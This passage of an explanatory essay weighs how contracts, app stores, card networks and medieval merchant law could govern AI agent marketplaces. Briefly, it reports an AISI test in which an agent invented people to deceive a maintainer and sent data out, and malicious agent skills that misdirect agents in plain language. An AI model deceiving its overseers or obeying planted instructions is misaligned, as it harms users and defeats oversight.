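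An AI marketplace could copy the fund but not that last requirement. A careless seller could move to a marketplace with no charge, and someone harmed by an agent outside any marketplace would have no fund to claim from.

### Can agents bargain with everyone?

The most ambitious reply is to include outsiders in the negotiation. In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining cost nothing, people affected by a harmful activity could reach an efficient deal with whoever caused it. A website owner who knew that an agent was about to visit would gain $49.50 on average from the test, and could offer $10 for it. The shop and the provider would accept, because the test costs $6.

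Such deals rarely happen because finding the other side and negotiating costs more than the deal is worth. Krier argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) that AI agents could make this bargaining cheap enough to become routine, with the state still setting basic rights and enforcing the results. Arbel made a related argument in 2023 about "nano contracts", agreements over matters too small to justify a contract today. As Arbel and colleagues summarise it, better contracting technology could even allow contracts for accidents. Two delivery robots approaching the same corner might agree on who goes first and who pays if they collide.

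This is promising when the people affected are few and known. A household under a drone delivery route could have its agent sell permission for daytime flights and refuse night ones, which would be a real improvement on having no say.

Unknown victims are much harder to include. Suppose the $5,000 loss could fall on any one of 10,000 website owners. The test is worth about half a cent to each of them. Running the agents that negotiate for them could easily cost more than what remains of that half cent after they pay for the test. Each owner would also do best to let the others pay, since the test protects everyone. If the shop needed every owner's permission instead, a single owner could hold out for most of the $10.

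If the shop is free to run the risk, website owners must pay the shop for their safety, and a dishonest firm could threaten to send careless agents just to collect the money. Giving the owners a right not to suffer the damage avoids this, but the shop's contracts cannot create that right for everyone. People with weaker agents might also get worse deals without noticing, as happened in Anthropic's Project Deal, and people with no agent would have nobody to bargain for them.

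Bargaining also requires someone to know about the risk and make an offer. In AISI's test, the agent was inventing people to deceive the maintainer, and AISI found out only when its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems.

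## What do app stores show about governing by contract?

App stores show that one company can govern the makers of two million apps by contract if it also controls whether those apps run. They also show that the company may use this power to protect its own income, and that courts can take years to stop it.

### How the stores govern developers

Developers who want to sell iPhone apps through Apple's store must sign the Developer Program License Agreement, an adhesion contract. It requires apps to follow Apple's App Review Guidelines, which Apple revises without negotiating, so developers promise to obey rules that Apple has not yet written. Google governs its Play store similarly, with a standard distribution agreement and a set of policies.

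Apple's staff and software review each new app and update before release. Google runs more than 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes on Play, and keeps checking afterwards. Either company can later remove an app or close the developer's account.

These contracts are unusually easy to enforce because Apple and Google also control the phone's software. In most countries, iPhone users can ordinarily install apps only from Apple's store, so a developer that Apple expels loses its iPhone app business there. Amazon, by contrast, could block Perplexity's assistant only after recognising it. Android users can install apps from elsewhere, but Google's Play Protect software scans those apps and can block any it identifies as dangerous. Google is also extending Play's identity checks to developers who distribute apps outside the store.

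### What the companies' figures leave out

Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* and Google's own review of the year give these totals:

| 2025 | Apple | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Kept out of the store | 2.09 million of 9.1 million submissions | More than 1.75 million apps |
| Developer accounts closed | 193,035 | More than 80,000 |
| Fraud or other risks blocked | $2.2 billion in transactions | 266 million risky installations from outside Play |

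The columns are not directly comparable. Apple, for instance, counts submissions, and a developer may submit the same app several times. Both companies also compile their own figures. IBTimes UK's *Apple's App Store released its annual report* notes that neither publishes audited fraud statistics.

The totals show how much the stores caught, but not how much they missed. Google blocked 2.36 million apps in 2024 and 1.75 million the following year, a fall of about a quarter. Google says this is because its defences now deter people from submitting bad apps, according to Engadget's *Google Play used AI to help block 1.75 million bad apps*. That may be true, but the number would also fall if Google's filters had become worse at spotting bad apps.

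Apple does publish one figure that shows the limits of review. *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) reports that Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps in 2025 for "bait-and-switch" changes. Developers got these apps through review as something harmless, such as a puzzle or a calculator, then altered them to commit financial fraud.

Developers who appeal Apple's decisions rarely win. In 2025 they appealed 26,305 app removals, and Apple restored 423 apps, or 1.6%. It reinstated 499 developer accounts after 10,127 appeals, or about 5%. Apple attributes the low rates to fraud or illegality in most of these cases. Outsiders cannot check this because Apple hears the appeals against its own decisions.

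Apple also has to handle complaints under the EU's Platform-to-Business Regulation. Apple's *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system* covers 48 cases. The company reversed its decision in five of them, including one in which it restored an app after the developer supplied more information. Five reversals are too few to show that the Regulation gets developers a fairer hearing, but they do show that Apple withdraws some penalties when it reviews them.

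### Protection for people who signed nothing

A store's rules can protect people who have never dealt with the developer. If an app copies its user's address book, for example, it collects the phone numbers of friends who may never have heard of it.

In 2012 a programmer discovered that Path, a social network, was uploading iPhone users' address books without asking. Apple said its guidelines already forbade this, yet Path had passed review. Apple then changed the phone's software so that no app could read the contacts until the user agreed. Enforcement no longer depended on a reviewer noticing a breach, but users could still agree without the consent of the friends in their address books.

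App review now catches many privacy problems before release. Apple cited privacy violations in more than 443,000 rejections in 2025, and Google stopped over 255,000 apps from getting excessive access to sensitive data.

The best evidence on whether review makes phones safer comes from outside the companies. In *How Did That Get In My Phone?*, Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge (2021) used a security firm's records from 12 million Android devices over four months of 2019 to trace how each app was installed and identify which apps were "unwanted", a category that covers malware and less dangerous nuisances. Google Play accounted for 87% of all installations but 67% of unwanted ones. Other app stores accounted for 5.7% of all installations but more than 10% of unwanted ones.

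Play was therefore safer per installation than its rivals, but most unwanted apps still came from it because most people get their apps there. Play's review may not explain the whole difference, since people who use other stores may also take more risks in general. The data are seven years old but, unlike the companies' totals, they measure what reached people's phones.

Central control also gives governments a single company to pressure. Apple removed 2,045 apps at governments' demand in 2025. Meduza's *Apple removed 1,213 apps at Russia’s internet regulator’s request in 2025* (2026) reports that the Russian total was 171 in 2024 and seven in 2022. China had the most removals in 2024, with 1,307 according to MacRumors' *Apple Shares 2024 App Store Data* (2025), but its total fell to 196 the next year. Apple removes such apps only in the country concerned, and some demands enforce reasonable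 laws. But Russia has previously made Apple remove VPN apps, which people use to get round censorship, and the store's control over installation reduced those users' privacy.

### Epic v. Apple

Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, tested the limits of Apple's App Store contract. Apple took a 30% commission on digital goods sold inside apps, and its *anti-steering* rule barred developers from directing users to other ways to pay. In August 2020 Epic deliberately broke the developer agreement by adding its own payment option to Fortnite. Apple removed the game, and Epic sued.

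Apple's contract with developers mostly survived Epic's legal challenge. Apple's *Appendix to Application Directed to the Honorable Elena Kagan to Stay Mandate* (2026) collects the main rulings. In September 2021, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected Epic's antitrust claims, which challenged Apple's control over app distribution and payments, and found that Epic had breached the agreement. But she found the anti-steering rule unfair under California's Unfair Competition Law because it hid prices that users needed to make an informed choice. In a one-page injunction, she ordered Apple to stop prohibiting buttons and links that lead to other ways to pay.

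The Ninth Circuit upheld most of this in 2023 but made two changes that matter for other platforms. Gonzalez Rogers had held that a contract nobody negotiated falls outside section 1 of the Sherman Act, the federal ban on agreements that restrain trade. The appeals court disagreed, so an operator cannot avoid that law by offering its terms on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. The court also held that the agreement's indemnity clause required Epic to pay the part of Apple's legal fees that resulted from Epic's breach.

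The injunction took effect in January 2024. Apple allowed links, but charged a 27% commission on purchases that users made within seven days of following one. On a $10 purchase inside the app, the developer kept $7. On a $10 purchase through a link, Apple took $2.70 and card processing typically cost the developer more than 30 cents, so a developer who used the court's remedy would typically keep less than $7.

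Apple also required the links to use one of five set wordings, barred developers from placing them inside a visible button, and sent customers who tapped them to a warning screen. It had considered either restricting the links' design without charging a commission, or charging a commission with few restrictions. It chose to combine the commission with the restrictions. Its staff had estimated how many customers would have to abandon their purchases partway through before linking out cost a developer more than it saved. At a hearing that May, Apple had no evidence that any large developer would accept the terms.

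In April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in contempt, banned any commission on linked purchases, and referred the company and one of its executives to prosecutors. That December the Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding but ruled that a complete ban on commissions went too far, and it sent the question of a fair fee back to the trial court. Apple (2026) quotes the appeals court as suggesting a fee based on costs "genuinely and reasonably necessary" for coordinating the links. Apple argues that this limit follows from the contempt finding, which it wants the Supreme Court to overturn.

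In *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed on 30 June 2026 to decide whether a court can hold a company in contempt for violating the "spirit" of an injunction that does not mention what the company did. The Court declined to consider Apple's separate challenge to how widely the injunction applies. A win for Apple could therefore undo the contempt ruling, but the order to allow links would remain.

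Justice Elena Kagan refused on 13 August to pause the fee proceedings. The U.S. Supreme Court's docket, *Apple Inc., Petitioner v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026), lists oral argument for 11 January 2027. As of 11 August, Apple could not charge anything on linked purchases in its US store, according to MacRumors' *Apple Can't Delay App Store Fee Fight While Waiting on Supreme Court* (2026).

Epic won the right to link in 2021, but developers could not use it on workable terms until 2025. Small developers could hardly have paid for that litigation. FBT Gibbons reads the case as a lesson about options that exist on paper but not in practice, and warns against treating it as a general attack on platform terms. An agent marketplace could let sellers offer lower prices on their own websites but withhold those prices from the agents that compare offers. It could also forbid sellers from giving agents a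 way to buy directly. An agent that reads only the marketplace's data would then miss the cheaper offer, though a human shopper might still find it.

### What the Digital Markets Act changed

The EU wrote its rules in advance instead of waiting for a developer to sue. The Digital Markets Act applies to "gatekeepers", very large platforms that the European Commission designates. Since March 2024, it has required Apple and Google to allow other app stores on their devices and to let developers promote, free of charge, cheaper offers available elsewhere. The two companies may still take security measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate.

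Apple opened iPhones in the EU to other stores but still runs a basic check, called *notarisation*, on every iPhone app, whichever store distributes it. It also began charging developers who accepted its new terms €0.50 for each first annual installation above one million. In April 2025, a week before the American contempt ruling, the Commission fined Apple €500 million because its terms still restricted steering. Apple appealed, and changed its terms again that June.

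Public rules gave users a choice of store, which Epic had failed to win in the American courts, and every developer could benefit without suing, but the argument over fees continued. Notarisation also shows that an operator can check software for safety without being its only seller. An agent marketplace could likewise certify agents that people buy elsewhere.

The Act is unlikely to apply to most agent marketplaces soon. The Commission normally looks for at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, and a new specialist catalogue would have far fewer.

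### Why an agent is harder to review than an app

An app reviewer examines much the same program that users will receive, although bait-and-switch apps change after approval. An agent's behaviour also varies with each request and the tools it can use, and its provider may replace the model without changing the listing.

Suppose a shopping agent orders the wrong quantity once in every 1,000 purchases. A reviewer who makes 20 test purchases has about a 2% chance of seeing the mistake:

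1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.02.

The reviewer would need about 3,000 purchases for a 95% chance, and those purchases would have to resemble what real users ask for. A new model could make the results out of date the next day.

Updates have already caused harm. In September 2025 the security firm Koi Security reported on postmark-mcp, a free add-on that let AI agents send email. Its first 15 versions worked as expected, but the 16th added a line of code that secretly copied every message to an outside address. Users who had checked the add-on when they installed it had no reason to look again, and the people they corresponded with had never had a chance to check it.

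ClawHub, a catalogue with almost no review, fared worse. It lists "skills", packages of instructions and code for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. In February 2026 Koi Security checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%. Most seemed to belong to a single campaign, in which the instructions required users to install a program that stole passwords and other data. At the time, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill.

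OpenClaw responded much as an app store would. It let users report skills and hid any skill with more than three reports. It then began scanning every skill with VirusTotal, a malware-detection service, blocking any it flagged as malicious and rescanning the rest daily. This should catch known malware, but a skill can also misdirect the agent in ordinary language, for example by telling it to forward invoices to a stranger. Such a skill may contain no harmful code, and OpenClaw acknowledged that a scanner may miss it.

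Agent marketplaces can adopt identity checks from app stores more easily than they can adopt review, and they need identity checks anyway for suspensions to work. Repeated checks after publication matter even more for agents than for apps, and operators could require a new test whenever a provider changes the model.

Apple's strongest control is harder for agent marketplaces to copy. ClawHub can delist a skill, but the agent and any copies of the skill are on users' own machines. An operator that hosts the agents or handles their payments has more control, because it can refuse a purchase even if its reviewers missed the fault that caused it.

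## What do card payment networks show?

Card networks show that private rules can govern dealings between millions of strangers when a bank that can pay backs each side and the law limits customers' losses. Visa's rules now cover purchases by AI agents, but no network has yet settled who pays when an agent misunderstands its instructions.

### How the rules reach strangers

Visa contracts with banks, not with the shop that sold the 100 mugs or the buyer whose agent ordered them. The *issuer* is the bank that provides the buyer's card, and the *acquirer* is the bank that accepts card payments for the shop, often through a processor. Visa says its published rules govern these institutions. It refers merchants to their agreement with their acquirer, and cardholders to their issuer.

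Each bank passes the rules on in its own contracts, so a buyer in Texas and a shop in Ohio are bound by compatible rules without negotiating any. Privity causes little trouble because each party only has to enforce its contract with the next party in the chain.

The chain also covers merchants that cannot pay. If a shop goes bankrupt before refunding a customer, its acquirer bears the loss, according to *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026) by Chargeflow, which sells merchants software for fighting chargebacks. The acquirer therefore has good reason to investigate a shop before signing it up, and may hold back part of its takings as a reserve. A trader that runs its agents through a company with no assets would find it harder to get past an acquirer than a marketplace's sign-up form.

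But everyone in the chain has signed something. A chargeback does nothing for the owner of a website that somebody else's agent has overloaded.

### From complaint to final ruling

If the shop refuses to take the mugs back, the buyer can dispute the $1,200 charge. With a Visa card, the dispute would go roughly like this:

1. The buyer complains to the issuer, normally within 120 days.
2. The issuer picks a reason code that fits the complaint, gives the buyer a temporary refund and sends a chargeback through Visa. The acquirer takes the $1,200 from the shop, usually with a fee.
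3. The shop accepts the loss or sends evidence, such as the order and proof of delivery. SeamlessChex puts the deadline at 30 days for Visa and 45 for Mastercard.
4. The issuer reviews the evidence. If it decides that the charge was valid, it takes back the refund and the shop gets its money.
5. If the issuer still sides with the buyer, it starts *pre-arbitration*, which gives the shop another chance to accept the loss.
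6. If the shop refuses, the issuer can ask Visa to rule. Stripe's *Chargeback arbitration* explains that a dispute gets this far only after both sides have been through every earlier step.

Visa processed 106 million disputes in 2025, 35% more than in 2019. Courts could not hear nearly that many. The dispute procedure is cheap because it relies on documents and nobody needs a lawyer, which suits a buyer with $1,200 at stake.

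The fairness of a card network's dispute process depends partly on who makes the final decision. Visa and Mastercard can overrule an issuer that favours its own customer. American Express often acts as both issuer and network, so it judges its own disputes, as Chargeflow (2026) points out.

Merchants also complain about *friendly fraud*, in which customers try to reverse purchases they made. Visa's *Chargebacks* describes a surge in such cases. A shop usually defends itself with the customer's browsing history and device data, but an agent may leave no browsing history, and the device data may belong to the agent provider. The shop then struggles to tell a dishonest customer from one who doesn't recognise what the agent bought.

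The mug buyer's chances depend on how the buyer describes the problem. "I never authorised this" leads to a fraud code, while "this isn't what I wanted" leads to a consumer dispute. The shop has a strong defence to the consumer dispute because it delivered exactly what the order specified.

### Making the careless side pay

Networks also use dispute rules to encourage security. Since October 2015, most US losses from counterfeit cards have fallen on whichever side failed to support chip security. If the bank issued a chip card but the shop swiped the magnetic stripe, the shop's side pays. Chargeflow's *EMV Liability Shift* (2026) notes that the result depends on how the shop took the payment, so the shop's side can still be liable even if the shop owns a chip reader.

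The card networks changed who paid for fraud and let each shop decide whether to buy a chip reader, so they did not need a mandate. Visa reported in 2019 that counterfeit fraud had fallen 87% at US merchants that had switched to chip readers. Total fraud fell by less because some criminals moved to online fraud.

The comparable measure online is *3-D Secure*, in which the issuer checks that the cardholder is present, for example with a code sent by text message. If the customer passes, the issuer usually bears the loss from a later fraud claim; otherwise the merchant does.

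Agents often fail this check. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* explains that the issuer looks for signs of a person, such as typing rhythm, but detects a computer in a data centre. The issuer then asks for a code or fingerprint that the agent cannot supply, so the payment fails.

Payments by agents don't fit the networks' usual categories either. A payment normally starts with a customer who is present, or with a merchant that the customer has already authorised, such as a gym collecting its monthly fee. An agent told to wait for a price drop may buy weeks later from a shop its user has never heard of.

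ChatGPT Wallet avoids both problems for now because its users approve each purchase themselves. For agents that buy without this approval, the networks run programmes in which the agent proves its identity and pays with a token. Chargeflow says the issuer typically carries the fraud risk on such payments. This shift covers only fraud, so it does not determine who pays when a properly identified agent orders the wrong thing.

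Merchants with too many disputes face fines and eventually exclusion. Visa's standard US threshold is at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes in a month, and a ratio of these to transactions of 1.5%. Mastercard's programme starts at 100 chargebacks a month and a similar ratio. The networks charge the merchant's acquirer, which normally passes the cost to the merchant and may close its account. Mastercard also keeps a list of merchants that acquirers have dropped. Merchants stay on the list for five years, which makes it hard for them to find another acquirer.

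Agents could push an honest shop over the line. In an example with invented figures, Chargeflow imagines a shop where 0.6% of ordinary orders end in a dispute. If agents place 20% of the orders and 6% of those lead to disputes, the overall rate is

20% × 6% + 80% × 0.6% = 1.68%.

At that rate, a shop with about 6,000 orders a month would reach Mastercard's minimum of 100 chargebacks, even if it were selling the same goods with the same care as before. These programmes count the disputes against the shop, even if one provider's faulty agent caused most of them, so the shop's safest response may be to block all agents.

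### What the law guarantees

Customer protection on payment cards comes from law as well as from the card networks. Congress added the $50 limit on credit cardholders' losses to the Truth in Lending Act in 1970, and in 1974 it required issuers to investigate billing errors. Regulation Z contains the detailed rules. Visa and Mastercard have since gone further with "zero liability" policies, under which cardholders normally pay nothing for unauthorised use. Banks and networks had a strong reason to build a good dispute system once the law stopped them from leaving most of the loss with customers.

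Debit cards come under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, which protect customers less than the rules for credit cards do. According to Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), a customer who reports an unauthorised debit within two business days of learning that the card was lost or stolen owes at most $50. After two days, the limit rises to $500. A customer who ignores a bank statement for more than 60 days can lose everything taken after the 60 days.

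All these limits apply only to *unauthorised* payments. The mug buyer authorised the agent to pay, but only for one mug.

For a debit card, the buyer would probably lose. Under the official interpretation of Regulation E, a customer who gives a card to a relative or co-worker is fully liable if that person overspends, until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting the person's payments. It is unsettled whether an AI agent counts as such a "person", but if the agent is only a tool, the buyer made the payment, so it is still authorised. The buyer would have a better case if a criminal had hijacked the agent, because Regulation E treats a payment as unauthorised if the person who made it obtained the card through fraud.

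FBT Gibbons calls this a gap in the regulation, which was written for payments that a customer had either authorised or not. In March 2026, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, asked the federal consumer finance regulator to ensure that people who use approved agents keep their right to have errors corrected. Chargeflow found no guidance on agents from the regulator as of November.

Credit card rules give the buyer a little more room to dispute a charge. Under Regulation Z, use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority", so whether a charge was authorised may depend on what the shop could see. Older cases are discouraging for buyers. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a man lent his card to a business associate and, by his account, told him to spend no more than $500. The associate charged about $5,300. An Alabama appeals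 court held that the charges were authorised because the cardholder had handed over the card voluntarily.

The buyer could instead claim a billing error, which includes goods that the customer did not accept or that the shop did not deliver as agreed. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) warns that people who simply dislike an agent's choice have an incentive to claim this kind of error. The mug buyer would have a stronger claim if they refused the delivery instead of unpacking it, but they would still have to explain why the order for 100 was not what they had agreed to.

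Goodwin thinks the law is mostly clear between customers and their banks, and that the main uncertainty is between users and agent providers. That seems right for debit cards and for business payments, where a bank that follows an agreed security procedure in good faith can usually hold the customer to the payment. But the law on credit cards is less clear than Goodwin suggests, because no reported ruling has applied the apparent-authority test to an AI agent.

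### What the networks now require of agents

Visa has gone furthest in writing agents into its binding rules. It released a framework for them on 18 April 2026, according to Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti (2026), in *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*. Goodwin says the agent provider must register with the network. Chargeflow summarises the main duties in the edition of 24 October:

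- The provider must verify the cardholder's identity and get the cardholder's consent before the agent stores a card or acts on payment instructions.
- The instructions must have an expiry date, and the agent may buy only within criteria the cardholder has set.
- The agent must pay with the token issued for it.
- An order confirmation must remain available for at least 120 days.
- Visa may disqualify a provider.

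The same section makes the cardholder responsible for the provider's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction" (quoted in TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*). If the agent orders 100 mugs after its user approved one, the provider has broken Visa's rule that it stay within the cardholder's criteria, but the cardholder is still responsible for the order. Visa could expel the provider, but that would not refund the cardholder's $1,200.

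The clause cannot override the Truth in Lending Act, so it will matter most in disputes that the law does not settle. Visa has not told issuers how much weight to give it.

The other networks rely more on programmes and promises:

| Document | Status | Registration and proof | Disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa Core Rules, section 4.1.23 | Binding | Registered provider, verified user, recorded instructions | Cardholder responsible, ordinary procedure |
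| Mastercard Agent Pay | Terms for agents that join | Registered agent, special tokens, record of the user's intent | Ordinary procedure |
| American Express Agent Purchase Protection | Announcement | Registered agent, authenticated intent | Future cover for agent errors |
| EMVCo framework | Draft | Common way to interpret the user's intent over time | No dispute rules |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol (OpenAI and Stripe) | Voluntary standard | Token limited to one merchant and cart total | Seller handles refunds and chargebacks |
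| Agent Payments Protocol (Google, now with the FIDO Alliance) | Voluntary standard | Signed records of the purchase and the payment approved | No rule on who pays |

Mastercard's *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* describes a programme that registers and verifies each agent before it may transact on the network. Yet FBT Gibbons found that Mastercard's public transaction rules did not mention agents. An agent that types a saved card number into an ordinary checkout page may therefore avoid the programme, in which case the sale falls under the usual rules for online payments.

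Mastercard is also developing a record for disputes, called Verifiable Intent, which it announced in March 2026. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* says it links a customer's identity, instructions and purchase in one tamper-resistant file. Unlike the Legal Context Protocol, which preserves the seller's terms, Verifiable Intent preserves the buyer's side of the transaction.

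Such records should prevent or settle the easy cases. Visa checks that each request for payment details matches the instructions the user authenticated. If the user had approved one mug for up to $15, a request for $1,200 should fail before the shop is paid.

They are less help when the instructions left something out, as with the 35-minute connection booked for a family with small children. Every record would show a valid payment. When people chose their own flights, nobody needed to check whether the purchase was what they meant, and TinyFish's *The Chargeback Form Has No Box for This* observes that the networks' published evidence categories do not cover that question.

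American Express has made the most generous promise. In April 2026 it said it would "in the future" protect eligible cardholders from charges caused by an agent's error, if the agent is registered and has sent proof of what the customer wanted. American Express has yet to publish the terms, and it did not say in the announcement whether the merchant would have to pay.

All of this is largely untested. TinyFish reports that agents made live purchases from four European merchants in July, with more than 30 issuers taking part. Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* describes liability as mostly unresolved once a dispute goes beyond simple fraud, and Visa's own consultants say the industry still needs liability frameworks for purchases made without a human present.

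These protections don't apply when an agent pays outside the card system. The x402 standard lets agents pay in *stablecoins*, cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value, and FBT Gibbons notes that it has no chargebacks. Some stablecoin issuers can freeze funds, but they generally do so at the request of courts or police, not of a customer disputing a purchase. A provider that wanted to avoid disputes could choose such a system, and many users would not realize they lacked chargebacks until they asked for a refund.

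### Fees and forbidden games

Merchants pay for the card system through fees, commonly 2% or more of a US credit card sale. Most of the money goes to the card's issuer as *interchange*, at rates the network sets. Merchants sued Visa, Mastercard and several banks in 2005, alleging that setting these rates was price-fixing. A settlement of past claims came to about $5.5 billion, but the dispute over future fees continued. A federal judge rejected a proposed deal in June 2024, and the networks offered another in November 2025. It would cut interchange rates by a tenth of a percentage point for five years and let merchants refuse some types of card.

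Networks have also restricted how merchants respond to the fees. American Express barred shops from encouraging customers to use cards with lower merchant fees, and in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018) the Supreme Court upheld the ban 5–4. It held that the states challenging the ban had to show harm to cardholders and merchants taken together, and that higher merchant fees alone were not enough. An AI agent could easily pick whichever card earned its user a discount, so a marketplace that takes a share of payments would have a similar reason to forbid merchants from offering such discounts.

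The network's power to exclude can also affect lawful sellers. In July 2025 an Australian campaign group, Collective Shout, urged payment companies to stop processing payments for sites that sold games depicting rape and incest. Valve, which runs the PC games store Steam, then banned content that might violate the standards of its payment processors, card networks or banks, and removed many adult games. About a week later itch.io, a marketplace for independent games, hid all its adult works from search while it reviewed them, and said it had not had time to warn their creators.

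Some of the games were deeply unpleasant, but itch.io hid everything with an adult label, including work that nobody had complained about. Mastercard said it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions, and that it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve replied that Mastercard had dealt with Valve's payment processors rather than with Valve, and that the processors had rejected Valve's policy of selling any legal game. The processors cited a Mastercard rule against transactions that "may damage the goodwill of the Corporation".

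Both accounts could be true. A vague rule at the top of the chain gives every company below it a reason to be cautious, since losing card payments would cost Steam far more than losing a few hundred games. The developers' only contract was with the store, so they had no procedure for challenging Mastercard's rule or the processors' reading of it. An agent marketplace that takes cards is subject to the same rule and could drop a lawful companion chatbot for the same reason.

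### Which conditions agent marketplaces share

The card system works largely because the money passes through companies that can send it back. A marketplace that handles its agents' payments has the same advantage, especially if it delays paying sellers until buyers have had time to complain. OpenAI has less control. Chargeflow reports that under the wallet's terms, OpenAI may share its purchase records but does not decide or fund refunds unless the law requires it.

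Expulsion from a card network is also a serious penalty, because few shops can do without Visa and Mastercard. A dominant marketplace could impose a similar penalty on a seller of agents, but a seller expelled from a small one would move to another. Relying on dominance is uncomfortable, though, because the same lack of alternatives lets card networks charge high fees and pressure stores into removing lawful games.

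Keeping disputes cheap to resolve also requires simple evidence. A bank clerk can check whether a shop read the card's chip or a courier delivered the parcel. Agent marketplaces can produce equally simple evidence about budgets, quantities and approved sellers. A card-style procedure should therefore suit disputes about those matters well, but it is a poor way to decide whether an agent took reasonable care.

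Agent marketplaces most clearly lack a liability shift that reaches the agent provider. When an agent ignores a recorded limit, present card rules make the cardholder or the merchant bear the loss, even though the provider could have prevented it. Visa already requires providers to register and follow the user's criteria, so it could tell when a provider had failed to do so. It could then charge the provider for the resulting chargebacks, and a marketplace could put the same rule in its platform contract without waiting for Visa. Large merchants can already negotiate something similar with agent platforms, according to Goodwin, but small ones rarely have the leverage.

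## What does the history of merchant law show?

Merchants have often kept one another honest by refusing to deal with cheats, but medieval merchants rarely relied on that alone. Counts, abbots and towns also ran courts that enforced merchants' contracts. This matters because supporters of private rules for global companies and the internet have long cited medieval trade as a precedent.

### The traditional story

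*Lex mercatoria*, or the law merchant, refers to commercial rules that medieval merchants supposedly made and applied themselves. Benson (2010), who supports the idea, describes it as a private body of customary law that governed virtually all trade in Europe and the Middle East by the end of the eleventh century. *The Twentieth-Century Origins of the Medieval Lex Mercatoria Thesis* (Dyble, 2025) separates three claims in the story: the law was the same everywhere, it was independent of political authorities, and it came from merchants' own customs.

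In a typical account of merchant law, a cloth merchant from Bruges and a spice merchant from Florence meet at a fair in Champagne, now in north-eastern France. If they quarrel, a court of senior merchants applies customs they both know. The loser pays, because a merchant who defied the court would soon have nobody to trade with.

Sachs (2002), in *The ‘Law Merchant’ and the Fair Court of St. Ives*, describes encountering this story in 2000 as an intern in the US Congress, while working on a memo about which state's law applies to website fraud. Many commentators wanted a "lex cyberspace" modelled on the medieval law merchant.

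### Why a cheat might pay

*The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) uses a mathematical model to explain why a merchant would obey a private court even after leaving the fair with somebody else's money.

Two merchants who trade every week have a reason to be honest, since either can stop trading if the other cheats. Merchants who never meet twice can still be honest if everyone knows how everyone else has behaved, because a cheat's next trading partner can punish him. In a large trading community, though, nobody has that much information. Milgrom and colleagues prove that if merchants never meet again and know nothing about each other's past, all of them cheat.

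They then add a judge who keeps records but cannot seize goods or jail anyone. Each trade has five steps:

1. Each merchant can pay the judge to find out whether the other has an unpaid judgment.
2. They trade, and each is either honest or cheats.
3. A victim can pay to bring a complaint, but only after having made the query in step 1.
4. If the complaint is valid, the judge orders the cheat to pay damages.
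5. The cheat can refuse. The judge then records the unpaid judgment, and nobody deals honestly with that merchant again.

Checking a stranger's record helps the whole community, so each merchant would like to save the fee and let others check. The rule in step 3 gives merchants a selfish reason to pay for the query by making it a condition of complaining.

Let an honest trade earn each merchant 1. A merchant who cheats an honest partner earns α, which is more than 1, and the partner loses β. If both cheat, neither earns anything. A query costs Q, a complaint costs C, and the judgment is J. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is how much the merchant values 1 earned in the next trade. It is close to 1 when merchants trade often. If no money is lost in transferring damages, honesty is stable when

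(1 − Q) × δ / (1 − δ) ≥ J ≥ the larger of (α − 1) and C.

The left side is the value of all the merchant's future trade. If J were higher than that, the cheat would leave instead of paying. J must also be at least α − 1, the extra profit from cheating, and at least C, or victims would not bother to complain.

Suppose an honest trade earns each merchant 100 coins. Cheating earns 300 and costs the victim 200. A query costs 25 coins, a complaint costs 50, and δ is 0.8. Each future trade is worth 75 coins after the query, so all of them together are worth

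75 × (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + …) = 75 × 4 = 300 coins.

The judgment must therefore be between 200 and 300 coins. At 250, a merchant who cheats and pays keeps 50 coins, less than the 100 he would have earned honestly. A merchant who has cheated anyway will pay 250 coins to keep future trade worth 300, and the victim will spend 50 coins to recover 250.

If the merchants trade less often and δ falls to 0.7, future trade is worth only 175 coins. No judgment works then, because any judgment large enough to deter cheating would also make the cheat leave for good.

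The judge may be dishonest too, for example by threatening to record a false judgment against anyone who won't pay a bribe. Milgrom and colleagues show that merchants may refuse to pay because they expect one payment to bring further demands, and that the judge then loses their fees. Their model doesn't solve the harder case, in which a cheat bribes the judge to hide a real judgment. A marketplace operator that takes a commission from a popular but dishonest seller has a similar temptation.

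### Who ran the courts?

Milgrom and colleagues based their judge partly on the Champagne fairs, which they thought had worked without state enforcement of contracts. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, find that public authorities did enforce contracts there. The counts of Champagne earned a great deal from the fairs and ran four levels of public courts. By the 1170s they were also appointing fair-wardens, who by the 1220s held a court throughout each fair. Merchants could register contracts there and sue people who had not paid. By the 1260s the wardens could fine debtors, confiscate goods and jail people.

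Foreign merchants could also use town and church courts, and some did. Edwards and Ogilvie think this competition between courts gave judges a reason to be fair. Their argument supports letting traders choose between courts more than it supports doing without public ones.

The fair at St. Ives, in eastern England, was similar. Sachs studied its court rolls, the best surviving records of an English fair from the period. The king had granted Ramsey Abbey the right to hold the fair. The abbot appointed the court's officers and kept its fines, and his men seized the goods of defendants who failed to appear. Merchants helped decide cases, but unfree villagers did the same in ordinary manorial courts.

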